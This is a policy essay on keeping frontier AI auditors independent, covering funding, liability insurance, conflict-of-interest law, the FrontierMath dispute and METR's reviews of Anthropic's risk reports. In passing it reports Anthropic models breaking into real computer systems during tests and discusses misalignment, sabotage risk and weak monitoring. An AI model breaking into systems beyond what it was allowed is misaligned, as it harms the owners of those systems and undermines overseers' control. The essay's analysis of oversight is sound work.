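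Whether free tokens should count as income depends on what the evaluator uses them for. An evaluator that tests a developer's model has to run it, and charging for that would be like charging a financial auditor to open the accounts. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the EU's Code of Practice expects developers to give external evaluators free access for testing. Tokens for an evaluator's general research or everyday programming are closer to a donation. A sensible rule would require developers to give auditors as much free access as they reasonably need for the audit, and would count any other free use at list price towards the cap on income from one client.

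Donors can also pay for computing. *Support Us*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for a computing budget from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. With a grant like that, an evaluator can buy tokens as an ordinary customer, though it may then depend more on the donor.

SE Gyges also traces links between METR's donors and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to being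 unable to prove it.

The links are a fair reason to doubt independence in appearance, but they are weaker evidence of actual influence. A donor who wanted to punish METR for a harsh report on Anthropic would have to act through RAND, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its tokens directly. The greater danger is that a few donors with similar ties could end up funding most of the field, leaving an evaluator that offended them with no other source of funding. Epoch AI lists more than $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 alone.

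AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, draws on a wider range of funders. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies most of its money. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and several current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free credits. Kahn reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years.

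AVERI plans some pilot audits but mostly works on how auditing should operate, so its donors have more to gain from its policy recommendations than from its audit findings. Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and AIUC is an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants someone to check compliance with them. These interests don't make the case for auditing wrong, but a legislator who reads AVERI's advice on private auditors should know that some of AVERI's funding comes from organisations that want a market for them.

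Other evaluators think companies should pay. Apollo Research generally asks for fair market value from the organisations it works for, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies, but offers discounts to non-profits and public bodies.

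When METR works without a fee, its donors in effect pay for a service to companies that could easily afford it, and the amount of auditing depends on what donors will give. Apollo can grow with demand when it charges, but it then has a reason to want the next contract. A levy would let both kinds of evaluator do paid work without a client. Until one exists, donations are the better way to fund the reports that developers would least like to pay for, provided that no single donor can close the evaluator down.

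### Liability insurance instead of paid verifiers

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), calls for mandatory insurance to cover the damages that developers owe to people their models harm. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, while a verifier that made the same mistake would mostly risk its reputation.

A LawAI blog post uses fire insurance to explain the logic. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for that, so the homeowner spends too little on fire-resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire that doesn't spread, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Insurance can also help when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Such a company has little financial reason to care about losses beyond its own assets, but an insurer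 that covers some of those losses has a financial reason to prevent them.

According to GovBuddy, California's legislature approved a changed version of SB 813 on 30 August 2026 and the governor signed it on 9 September, after the essay reported that the bill had failed this session. The version the essay describes would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met a private verifier's standards. The final law contains no shield, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. The lack of a shield helps the case for insurance, because liability insurance can influence a developer only if victims can sue it.

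One objection is that insurers can't price catastrophes that have never happened. They normally estimate risk from past claims, and there are none for an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Insurers are already wary of much smaller risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If a law required insurance that no company would sell, the government would have to stop frontier development, waive the requirement or provide the insurance itself.

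Insurers also have limited capital. In another invented example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage, so society's expected loss is $2 billion a year. An insurer whose payout is capped at $10 billion has an expected loss of only $10 million a year. If better safeguards halved the risk, society would gain $1 billion a year and the insurer $5 million. The insurer would still have reason to pay for a thorough audit at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, but it would gain too little to insist on safeguards that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, such as a long delay to a profitable release.

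Competition could weaken an insurer's judgment as well. A developer would probably choose its own insurer, and the one that most underestimated the risk could offer the lowest price. Unlike a lenient auditor, that insurer would eventually lose money from its mistake. But if the chance of a claim were 1 in 1,000 a year, the insurer would have a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and in that time it could collect premiums and pay its managers bonuses.

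AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* is one of several proposals for finding more capital. It suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets while the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of their money goes towards the losses. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. Investors would want good information about the risk before they bought, so the bonds could also create demand for strict audits. However, if the contract defined catastrophe narrowly, investors would have little reason to care about other disasters.

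Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover the risks that private insurers can't. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay according to the risk they create. This would let the government reward safer companies directly. It could also let politicians favour a friendly developer with a low price, so the officials who set the price would need protection from political pressure. Trout acknowledges that even a government could not pay for a catastrophe that threatened human survival.

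Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses a scheme in which AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms do through jointly owned insurers. Each company would have a reason to want its rivals audited strictly, whereas those who pay auditors rarely have a reason to want strict audits. But rivals could also use an audit to slow each other down, or agree to keep bad news within the group because a public scandal would hurt them all.

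None of these schemes removes the need for auditors. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls lack of information the market's most basic failure. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed a way to check customers' controls. Frontier developers are fewer and easier to inspect than the thousands of businesses that use AI, but an insurer would still need someone with the skill and access to examine them.

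The developer's insurer could hire the auditor, who would then have a client that loses money if the audit misses something. But the insurer would want the findings for its own use and might keep them secret from competitors and the public. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore also have to require the auditor to send its full report to the regulator and the insurer at the same time.

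## Ruling out conflicts of interest among auditors and their staff

Even if a neutral body assigns the auditor and a common fund pays it, the people doing the audit may own shares in the developer, advise it on other matters or hope to work there. Rules can ban these ties, limit them, impose a waiting period or only require the auditor to disclose them. Regulators also need a way to catch people who break the rules, because most of these ties can't be detected from the audit.

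### Shares in the audited company

Brundage and colleagues would set stricter rules for lead auditors than for the rest of the team. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit and would have to disclose indirect interests, such as units in a fund that owns the shares. Everyone else would only have to disclose their shares, because a ban for the whole team might leave too few auditors.

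The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor, but the ban would apply only to firms. For individuals, the bill only requires the audit report to list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. Read literally, it would disqualify a firm that owned $1,000 of the developer's shares but not one whose lead auditor personally owned $5 million of them, provided the report disclosed this. The developer would pay the fine for breaking the ban, so it would have good reason to check a firm's holdings before hiring it.

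Both bans cover only the company under audit, so an auditor could still own shares in a rival developer and profit from a harsh report.

Experience in accounting suggests that regulators can't rely on auditors to disclose their shares in the companies they audit. In January 2000, the SEC released a report by an investigator who had found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, many of them investments in audit clients. Nearly half of the firm's partners admitted to at least one breach, and random checks suggested that over three-quarters had failed to report at least one. For a private AI developer, an inspector could compare the names of the audit team with the company's register of shareholders, though this would miss shares held through an investment vehicle. For a listed developer, the inspector would need statements from the auditors'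 brokers.

### Consulting for the audited company

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, sets independence rules for auditors who check whether companies' AI controls comply with state law. The rules will apply from 2029, when the state opens its register of AI auditors. The enacted text forbids auditors from evaluating anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The ban has no time limit, so a firm that wrote a developer's emergency plan in 2029 could not audit that plan in 2035.

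But the ban covers only audits of the auditor's own work. A firm could earn $1 million a year for auditing a developer's safety controls and $5 million for advising it on payroll. The law would stop this only if someone decided that the payroll contract "would reasonably be expected to impair" the firm's independence, and that decision would be easy to dispute.

A cap would be simpler to enforce. EU company-audit law limits an auditor's continuing income from permitted consulting to 70% of its average audit fees from the same client, which would be $700,000 a year in this example. Breaches would also be easy to find, because payments for advice appear in the developer's accounts. Companies listed in the United States must already publish what they pay their auditors for audits and for other services.

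### How California shortened its ban on job moves

California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025. Her bill barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and it expressly overrode the state's general protection of people's freedom to change jobs. In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which she chairs, amended the bill to "further restrict the revolving door between auditors and auditees", according to the committee's *AB 1405* (2025). On 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes, the state Senate replaced most of these rules.

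| Version | Job with the company after the audit | Earlier job with the company | Financial interest in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Banned for 12 months | No rule | Banned, unless necessary for the audit |
| April 2025 | Banned for 12 months | No audit if the company employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | Banned, except payment for the audit |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Allowed; nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job while taking part in the audit | No audit work for 12 months after a job with material involvement in its subject | Banned if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |

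Under the enacted law, an auditor can accept a job with the developer as soon as she finishes a favourable report. She can't discuss the job during the audit, but she can hope for it, and she may know that the developer hires people like her even if it hasn't made her an offer.

The enacted rule is stricter than the earlier drafts in some ways. The drafts let an auditor negotiate during the audit for a job starting a year later. They also applied to the "AI auditor", which could be a person or a company, so a firm could have argued that the ban didn't cover its employees. The enacted rule clearly covers individuals.

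The final law also applies to more audits than earlier drafts did. Those drafts covered only independent audits that a state statute required, and the Assembly's final analysis noted that California had not yet enacted any such requirement for AI. The enacted rules cover any audit of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, including audits the company chooses to have. California dropped the waiting period when it extended the rules to these audits, which companies already have reason to buy.

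The official analyses do not identify who asked for the shorter ban. The Assembly's summary for its final vote, which passed the bill 60 to 6, lists three Senate amendments: the delay to 2029, an exemption for accountants and a limited power to investigate auditors. It does not mention the removal of the 12-month ban.

A late-August list of the bill's supporters includes Anthropic, Fathom, Common Sense Media and the compliance auditor A-LIGN, none of which appears in a mid-August list. Anthropic and A-LIGN could both benefit if auditors can change jobs freely. But in its published statement, Anthropic praises the bill for helping to create a supply of qualified auditors and doesn't mention job moves. Business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill before and after the rewrite, so if the change was a concession to them, it did not win their support.

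The bills' authors may also have made the change themselves. MLex reported an earlier announcement by Bauer-Kahan and Jerry McNerney, whose bill is SB 813, that they were amending their two bills to work together. The timing of the new support is weak evidence of a deal with a developer or an audit firm.

The accountants' exemption seems to have come from an objection by the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants and said in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping regulation. The enacted law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow those of their own profession. This holds accountants to a stricter rule on share ownership than other AI auditors, because their professional code bars members of the audit team from owning any shares in the client.

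The state's Government Operations Agency can adopt further independence standards, so it could restore a waiting period without a new law. Accountants would probably be exempt from the waiting period too, because their exemption covers any standards the agency adds. A large accounting firm could then offer recruits an easier route to a job at a developer than a specialist evaluator could.

### Stricter rules for accountants and online platforms

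Other laws set firmer limits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's rules govern the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act governs the yearly audits of how the largest online platforms and search engines handle risks such as illegal content.

| Tie | Sarbanes-Oxley Act and SEC rules | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | No direct holdings by the firm, the audit team, or their spouses and dependants | No conflicts of interest; the audit report includes a declaration of interests |
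| Consulting | Ban on listed services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial systems | No other services on the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit |
| Job moves | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit in the previous year | No set period |
| Long service | The lead partner must leave after five years and stay away for five | The same organisation may audit for at most 10 years in a row |

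The European rule on consulting would close a gap in the California law, AB 1405. Under the European rule, an auditor has to promise in advance not to take related consulting work from the platform for a year after the audit, so the platform can't immediately reward it with a contract. AB 1405 sets no waiting period for later consulting, so a developer could offer its auditor a contract the week after the audit ends.

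Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an auditor may take a job at a company she has audited, but if she becomes its finance chief too soon, the company must find another audit firm. Copying this rule could backfire in AI, because a developer could get rid of a strict audit firm by hiring one of its staff. Few listed companies would fill their top finance job for that purpose, but the tactic would be easy if the rule covered every member of an AI audit team. It would be safer to forbid the developer to employ anyone from the audit team for a year, fine it if it does, and leave the audit firm in place.

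Breaches of a ban on developers hiring their former auditors would be fairly easy to detect. Developers know whom they hire, so a regulator could require each one to report yearly on any staff who had worked on its audits. Former auditors also often announce new jobs themselves. The ban would need to cover paid advisers and contractors, or developers could avoid it by hiring former auditors in those roles.

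### Replacing auditors who have stayed too long

Neither AB 1405 nor the FRONTIER Act limits how long an auditor may serve the same developer. The Digital Services Act's ten-year limit would be too long for AI, since OpenAI was only about a year old ten years ago. American rules limit the lead partner to five years with the same client, which removes the person most likely to have become close to the client while keeping the firm's knowledge. But the firm still wants to keep the client, and at a small evaluator the new leader will often have worked under the old one.

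The limit should also depend on how much time auditors spend with the developer. An auditor embedded in the developer's offices might have to leave after two years, while one who visits for a month each year could stay for five. The break afterwards needs a minimum length too, or the same two people could take turns.

A rotation rule is easy to check if audit reports list the people who did the work. The FRONTIER Act would require each compliance audit report to include that list and the lead auditor's signature, so an inspector could count how many years each person had served. Signatures may also improve the audits. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which requiring lead auditors to sign financial audits led to better results.

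### Family ties and donors

American rules for accountants treat shares owned by an auditor's spouse like the auditor's own. The proposals for AI are much less specific. AB 1405 refers to any "other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, which could include marriage to one of the developer's executives. The FRONTIER Act's ban would not cover such a marriage, though the audit report would have to disclose it if it counted as a conflict. Brundage and colleagues say detailed standards for borderline cases still need work.

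Outsiders can rarely see family ties, so regulators have to depend on signed declarations and on tips from colleagues. A declaration should at least cover the jobs and shareholdings of everyone in the auditor's household. An auditor who lies on it should lose the right to audit, since anyone with a conflict can declare it and step aside from that one audit.

The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that evaluators should not depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on their boards. A cap on each donor's share of the budget would limit dependence on one funder, but it would have to apply to connected donors as a group. Otherwise, four investors in the same developer could each give 20% of an evaluator's budget under a 25% cap. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax filings, but charities generally do not have to name their donors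 publicly, so a regulator would need the right to see the evaluator's donor list.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

Most current practice relies on disclosure. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. According to Brundage and colleagues, the forum recommends the standard as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators, so it binds only those who adopt it.

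A dispute in January 2025 shows what can happen without such terms. In November 2024, Epoch AI had released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying or would have special access.

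After criticism on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI for independent checks.

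No evidence has emerged that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's test. There were innocent explanations for the gap. The public model was a different version, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But readers who saw the 25% figure before they learned of the funding had no reason to ask about these differences.

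Disclosure failed here because OpenAI's contract controlled its timing. An evaluator's duty to disclose therefore has to override any confidentiality clause and apply both before the work starts and when the results come out. Disclosure does little to correct bias, but early disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part. It would not have dealt with OpenAI's access to the answers, so the separate set of problems mattered more for the accuracy of the scores.

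### Strict bans and the shortage of experts

The main objection to strict bans is that they exclude the people who know the most. How many people a ban excludes depends on how the legislature words it. Suppose 60 people are qualified to audit six frontier developers, and 30 of them own shares in one of those companies, with five shareholders per company. A ban on owning shares in the audited company would exclude five people from each audit, while a ban on owning shares in any frontier developer would exclude all 30 from every audit.

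These numbers are invented, and the largest developers probably have many more former employees with shares. The five excluded people may also understand that company's systems best. Still, the example suggests that a ban for the whole team could be practical if it covered only shares in the audited company. Team members could then keep shares in rivals if they disclosed them, except for the lead auditor, who has the most influence over the conclusions.

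Some experts could also sell their shares, though this takes longer when the developer is private. Tax can be another obstacle, because selling shares that have risen a hundredfold produces a huge bill. When federal officials must sell assets to avoid a conflict, American law lets them postpone the tax if they reinvest in approved funds. Congress could offer auditors the same terms.

If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people who recently worked at a developer, Brundage and colleagues suggest that these people could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work, but they reply that this could happen under any conflict rules and that signing makes the lead auditor answerable for the findings.

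That reply is only partly convincing, because a lead auditor who doesn't understand a test can sign its results in good faith. A better protection would be to give people with conflicts only work that someone else can repeat. For example, a former employee could build a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and a colleague without ties to the developer could run it again. The former employee should not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since nobody can check that judgment by rerunning a test.

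Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to justify and prominently disclose any departure from the usual safeguards. Legislators could add an expiry date to each exception, so that exceptions made because of a shortage don't outlast it.

The shortage of auditors is a much weaker argument against waiting periods for auditors who want to join a developer. A ban on hiring developers' recent employees removes people who could audit today, while a waiting period keeps existing auditors in the field for longer. Some people may refuse to become auditors if it delays a better-paid job, but a levy could fund their pay during the wait, or they could spend the year auditing other companies. California dropped the waiting period for departing auditors and kept a limit on hiring recent employees, the rule that immediately reduces the supply of auditors.

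## Securing access and the freedom to report

An auditor with no financial tie to a developer still needs access to the developer's records, staff and models, and often its permission to publish. The developer can therefore weaken a report by answering requests slowly or limiting what the auditor may publish.

### How a developer can steer an audit

Suppose an auditor has eight weeks to check whether a developer tests its models before employees use them. The developer delivers the test records in week six. It offers interviews with two managers but not with the engineers who ran the tests, and it lets the auditor try the released model instead of the version employees used. Everything in the final report may be true, even though the auditor has barely examined whether testing came before employee use.

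A contract or a law can counter each of these tactics with a specific term. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, includes some of these terms for the licensed verifiers who would assess very large developers.

| What the developer controls | Term that answers it | What the FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A deadline for each request, and extra time if the developer misses it | "Timely" access, with no number of days |
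| Documents | A right to unredacted records, and a published list of refusals | Unredacted records that are reasonably necessary; the report must describe material limits |
| Staff | Private interviews with people the auditor picks, whom the company releases from confidentiality | Access to personnel, with nothing on privacy or confidentiality |
| Model versions | Access to the versions in internal use, and a signed statement of which version the auditor tested | Access to systems, including for models in internal use; no signed statement |
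| Confidentiality terms | A short list of protected secrets, and freedom to report to authorities | Terms must be reasonable and narrowly tailored; verifiers may report violations |
| Drafts | A short period to correct factual errors, and a record of every change | No rule on drafts |
| Continued access | Access until the final report, and a right to publish that outlasts the contract | No bar on replacing a verifier |

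A developer that withheld access from a verifier would face the bill's daily fine, but the verifier's duty to describe limits on its access may be more useful, because people drafting a contract cannot foresee every obstacle. The bill does not extend this duty to the auditors who check compliance. They must describe the information they reviewed, but they need not report which requests the developer refused.

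Some voluntary contracts already contain good terms. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and it later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Without that permission, engineers might withhold information in interviews for fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. But the contract lasts only eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, so Anthropic could decline to extend it even if the investigators found something alarming in week seven.

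SE Gyges objects more broadly that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know the company can remove them. This is true of any voluntary arrangement. A right to publish after the contract ends would reduce the problem, because a company would know that an evaluator it expelled could publicize the expulsion. But the evaluator could report only what it had seen before it left.

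### What METR could say about Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review that shows how an evaluator can disclose the limits on its own work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication.

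Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed all this at the top of the review. They also stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed the draft. They did make minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to its comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and the reviewers said these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned that the omitted examples reflected badly on the monitoring, without seeing them. An auditor should always have the right to disclose this much, because a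 public report can be accurate in every statement and still give a better impression than the full one.

The reviewers' harsh wording suggests that the veto did not intimidate them much. But a veto also limits what readers can infer from published reviews. If a developer commissioned four reviews and blocked the worst, the public would see three honest, unredacted reviews and never learn of the fourth. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but a statement at the top of a published review can't rule it out.

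Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials whose sponsors withheld bad results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Developers and auditors could likewise announce each audit, its scope and the report's due date before work begins, so that a missing report would be obvious.

### From a veto to heavy redaction

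Anthropic changed its terms that same month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The reviewers of the risk report had started work under the older terms, although their review came out five days after the announcement.

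Six people cannot watch everything at a company with thousands of employees, so they depend on staff to tell them where to look. There is also little agreed practice to protect them. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's September announcement of a similar arrangement with the consulting firm, acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

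Two METR publications from November describe an assessment in which the evaluator had more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

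METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The review written under a veto appeared in full, while Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the later assessment, probably because METR had learned much more confidential information by then. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of an auditor's independence, since a report by an auditor that saw nothing confidential would need no redaction.

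The deeper access benefited the public, because without the private report METR could not have corrected the impression that Anthropic's public one gave. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

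Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since helping every developer speed up could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider can't tell which purpose was behind a particular cut.

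In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing more because the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled ways to measure the risk, and safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. The November assessment supports her. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they were not unanimous, and they said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Other experts might read the hidden evidence differently, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

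One compromise would be to set an expiry date for commercial redactions. Details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will probably be much less useful to rivals in 2028, but researchers could still use them to check METR's estimate. Until then, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence in confidence and publish whether it agrees with the estimate.

### Handling drafts openly

A company that reads a draft audit can remove a criticism by fixing the problem before publication. The fix is welcome, but readers then don't learn how the company performed before the audit. METR handled this well when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one covering the expected changes, with an appendix on the differences.

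An evaluator needs to see both the redacted and unredacted versions of a company's document to judge whether the company removed secrets or embarrassing information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic shared both versions of its draft report on the risk of sabotage by earlier models.

METR used another arrangement when it studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. According to METR, they had no editorial control. The public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), opens with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement takes an evaluator almost no effort to write, and its absence would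 be a warning sign, so contracts should guarantee the right to include one.

### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the fullest argument for restricting what outsiders see. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers protect training data and model weights. It also recommends requiring assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it. The Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat them, and that repeating a developer's tests exactly may require secrets or equipment that the developer cannot safely share.

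Events in 2026 gave these concerns some support. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the break-ins that the company reported in July began with a configuration error in an outside evaluator's test environment. The error gave internet access to models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. An auditor holding the weights of several frontier models would be an attractive target for spies, and a leak could do more harm than the problems the auditor was looking for.

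The minimum-information rule works well for a narrow test, such as measuring whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because the developer can list what the expert needs. It works badly for an audit, because an auditor is partly looking for things the developer has not mentioned, which the auditor can't specify in advance. The Frontier Model Forum says that its report does not cover broader auditing, so a developer that cites the report to limit an audit is applying it beyond its stated scope.

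Security also depends more on how auditors see information than on how much they see. A developer can let auditors read sensitive files on its own computers, in its building, without letting them take copies. The FRONTIER Act would allow this for compliance audits, along with restrictions on taking notes.

The restrictions could go too far, however. The bill requires terms for licensed verifiers to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, but it doesn't say this about terms for compliance auditors. It also requires verifiers to keep their supporting material for at least five years, but for compliance audits it requires only the developer to keep the unredacted report. A developer could therefore forbid a compliance auditor from keeping any notes, and if the two later disagreed about what the records showed, only the developer would have evidence. A regulator could prevent this by holding a sealed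 copy of the auditor's notes.

### The FRONTIER Act's reporting timetable

For a very large developer, the bill sets out who must receive the verifier's findings and by when. If everyone used all the time allowed, a report delivered on 1 March would lead to the following steps.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The verifier sends its full report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time |
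| 14 | 15 March | The developer tells the verifier how it has carried out, or will carry out, the recommended repairs |
| 21 | 22 March | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough |
| 30 | 31 March | The developer sends the Under Secretary its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

The full report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over finished findings before the government has read them. The developer could still press for changes to an earlier draft.

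The later steps give the developer more control. The verifier sends its opinion on the repairs to the developer, which then passes it to the Under Secretary. The developer would risk a fine if it left out something material, but it would be simpler for the verifier to send the opinion to both at once, as it does with the report. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish that opinion, so the public could read that a developer had a dangerous weakness without learning that the verifier considered the promised repair inadequate.

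The developer also publishes the "high-level summary" of the findings, which is all most people will read. The bill doesn't require the verifier to approve the summary. If nine of ten safeguards worked, the developer could truthfully open with those nine and mention the failure only in the last line. The verifier could write the summary instead, at no extra cost.

The bill has a faster procedure for reporting problems between regular reports. If a verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the verifier has another seven to give its opinion. The developer must send both the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by day 21.

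But the duty to publish covers only regular reports. Suppose a verifier issued a favourable report in January and withdrew its conclusion a week later. The next regular report might not be due until July, and the developer would have another 30 days to publish it. For about seven months, the developer could leave the favourable report on its website without mentioning the withdrawal. Congress could fix this by requiring a notice of withdrawal within a few days, even if the reasons had to stay secret for longer.

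The yearly compliance audit has weaker reporting rules. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any participating state attorneys general. A separate clause requires the developer to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, so the Under Secretary should eventually see the whole report, but up to a month later and only from the audited company. Requiring the auditor to send the report directly to the Under Secretary would fix both problems.

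### Who decides whether a redaction is fair

The published version of a verifier's report may omit information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It must describe and justify each redaction.

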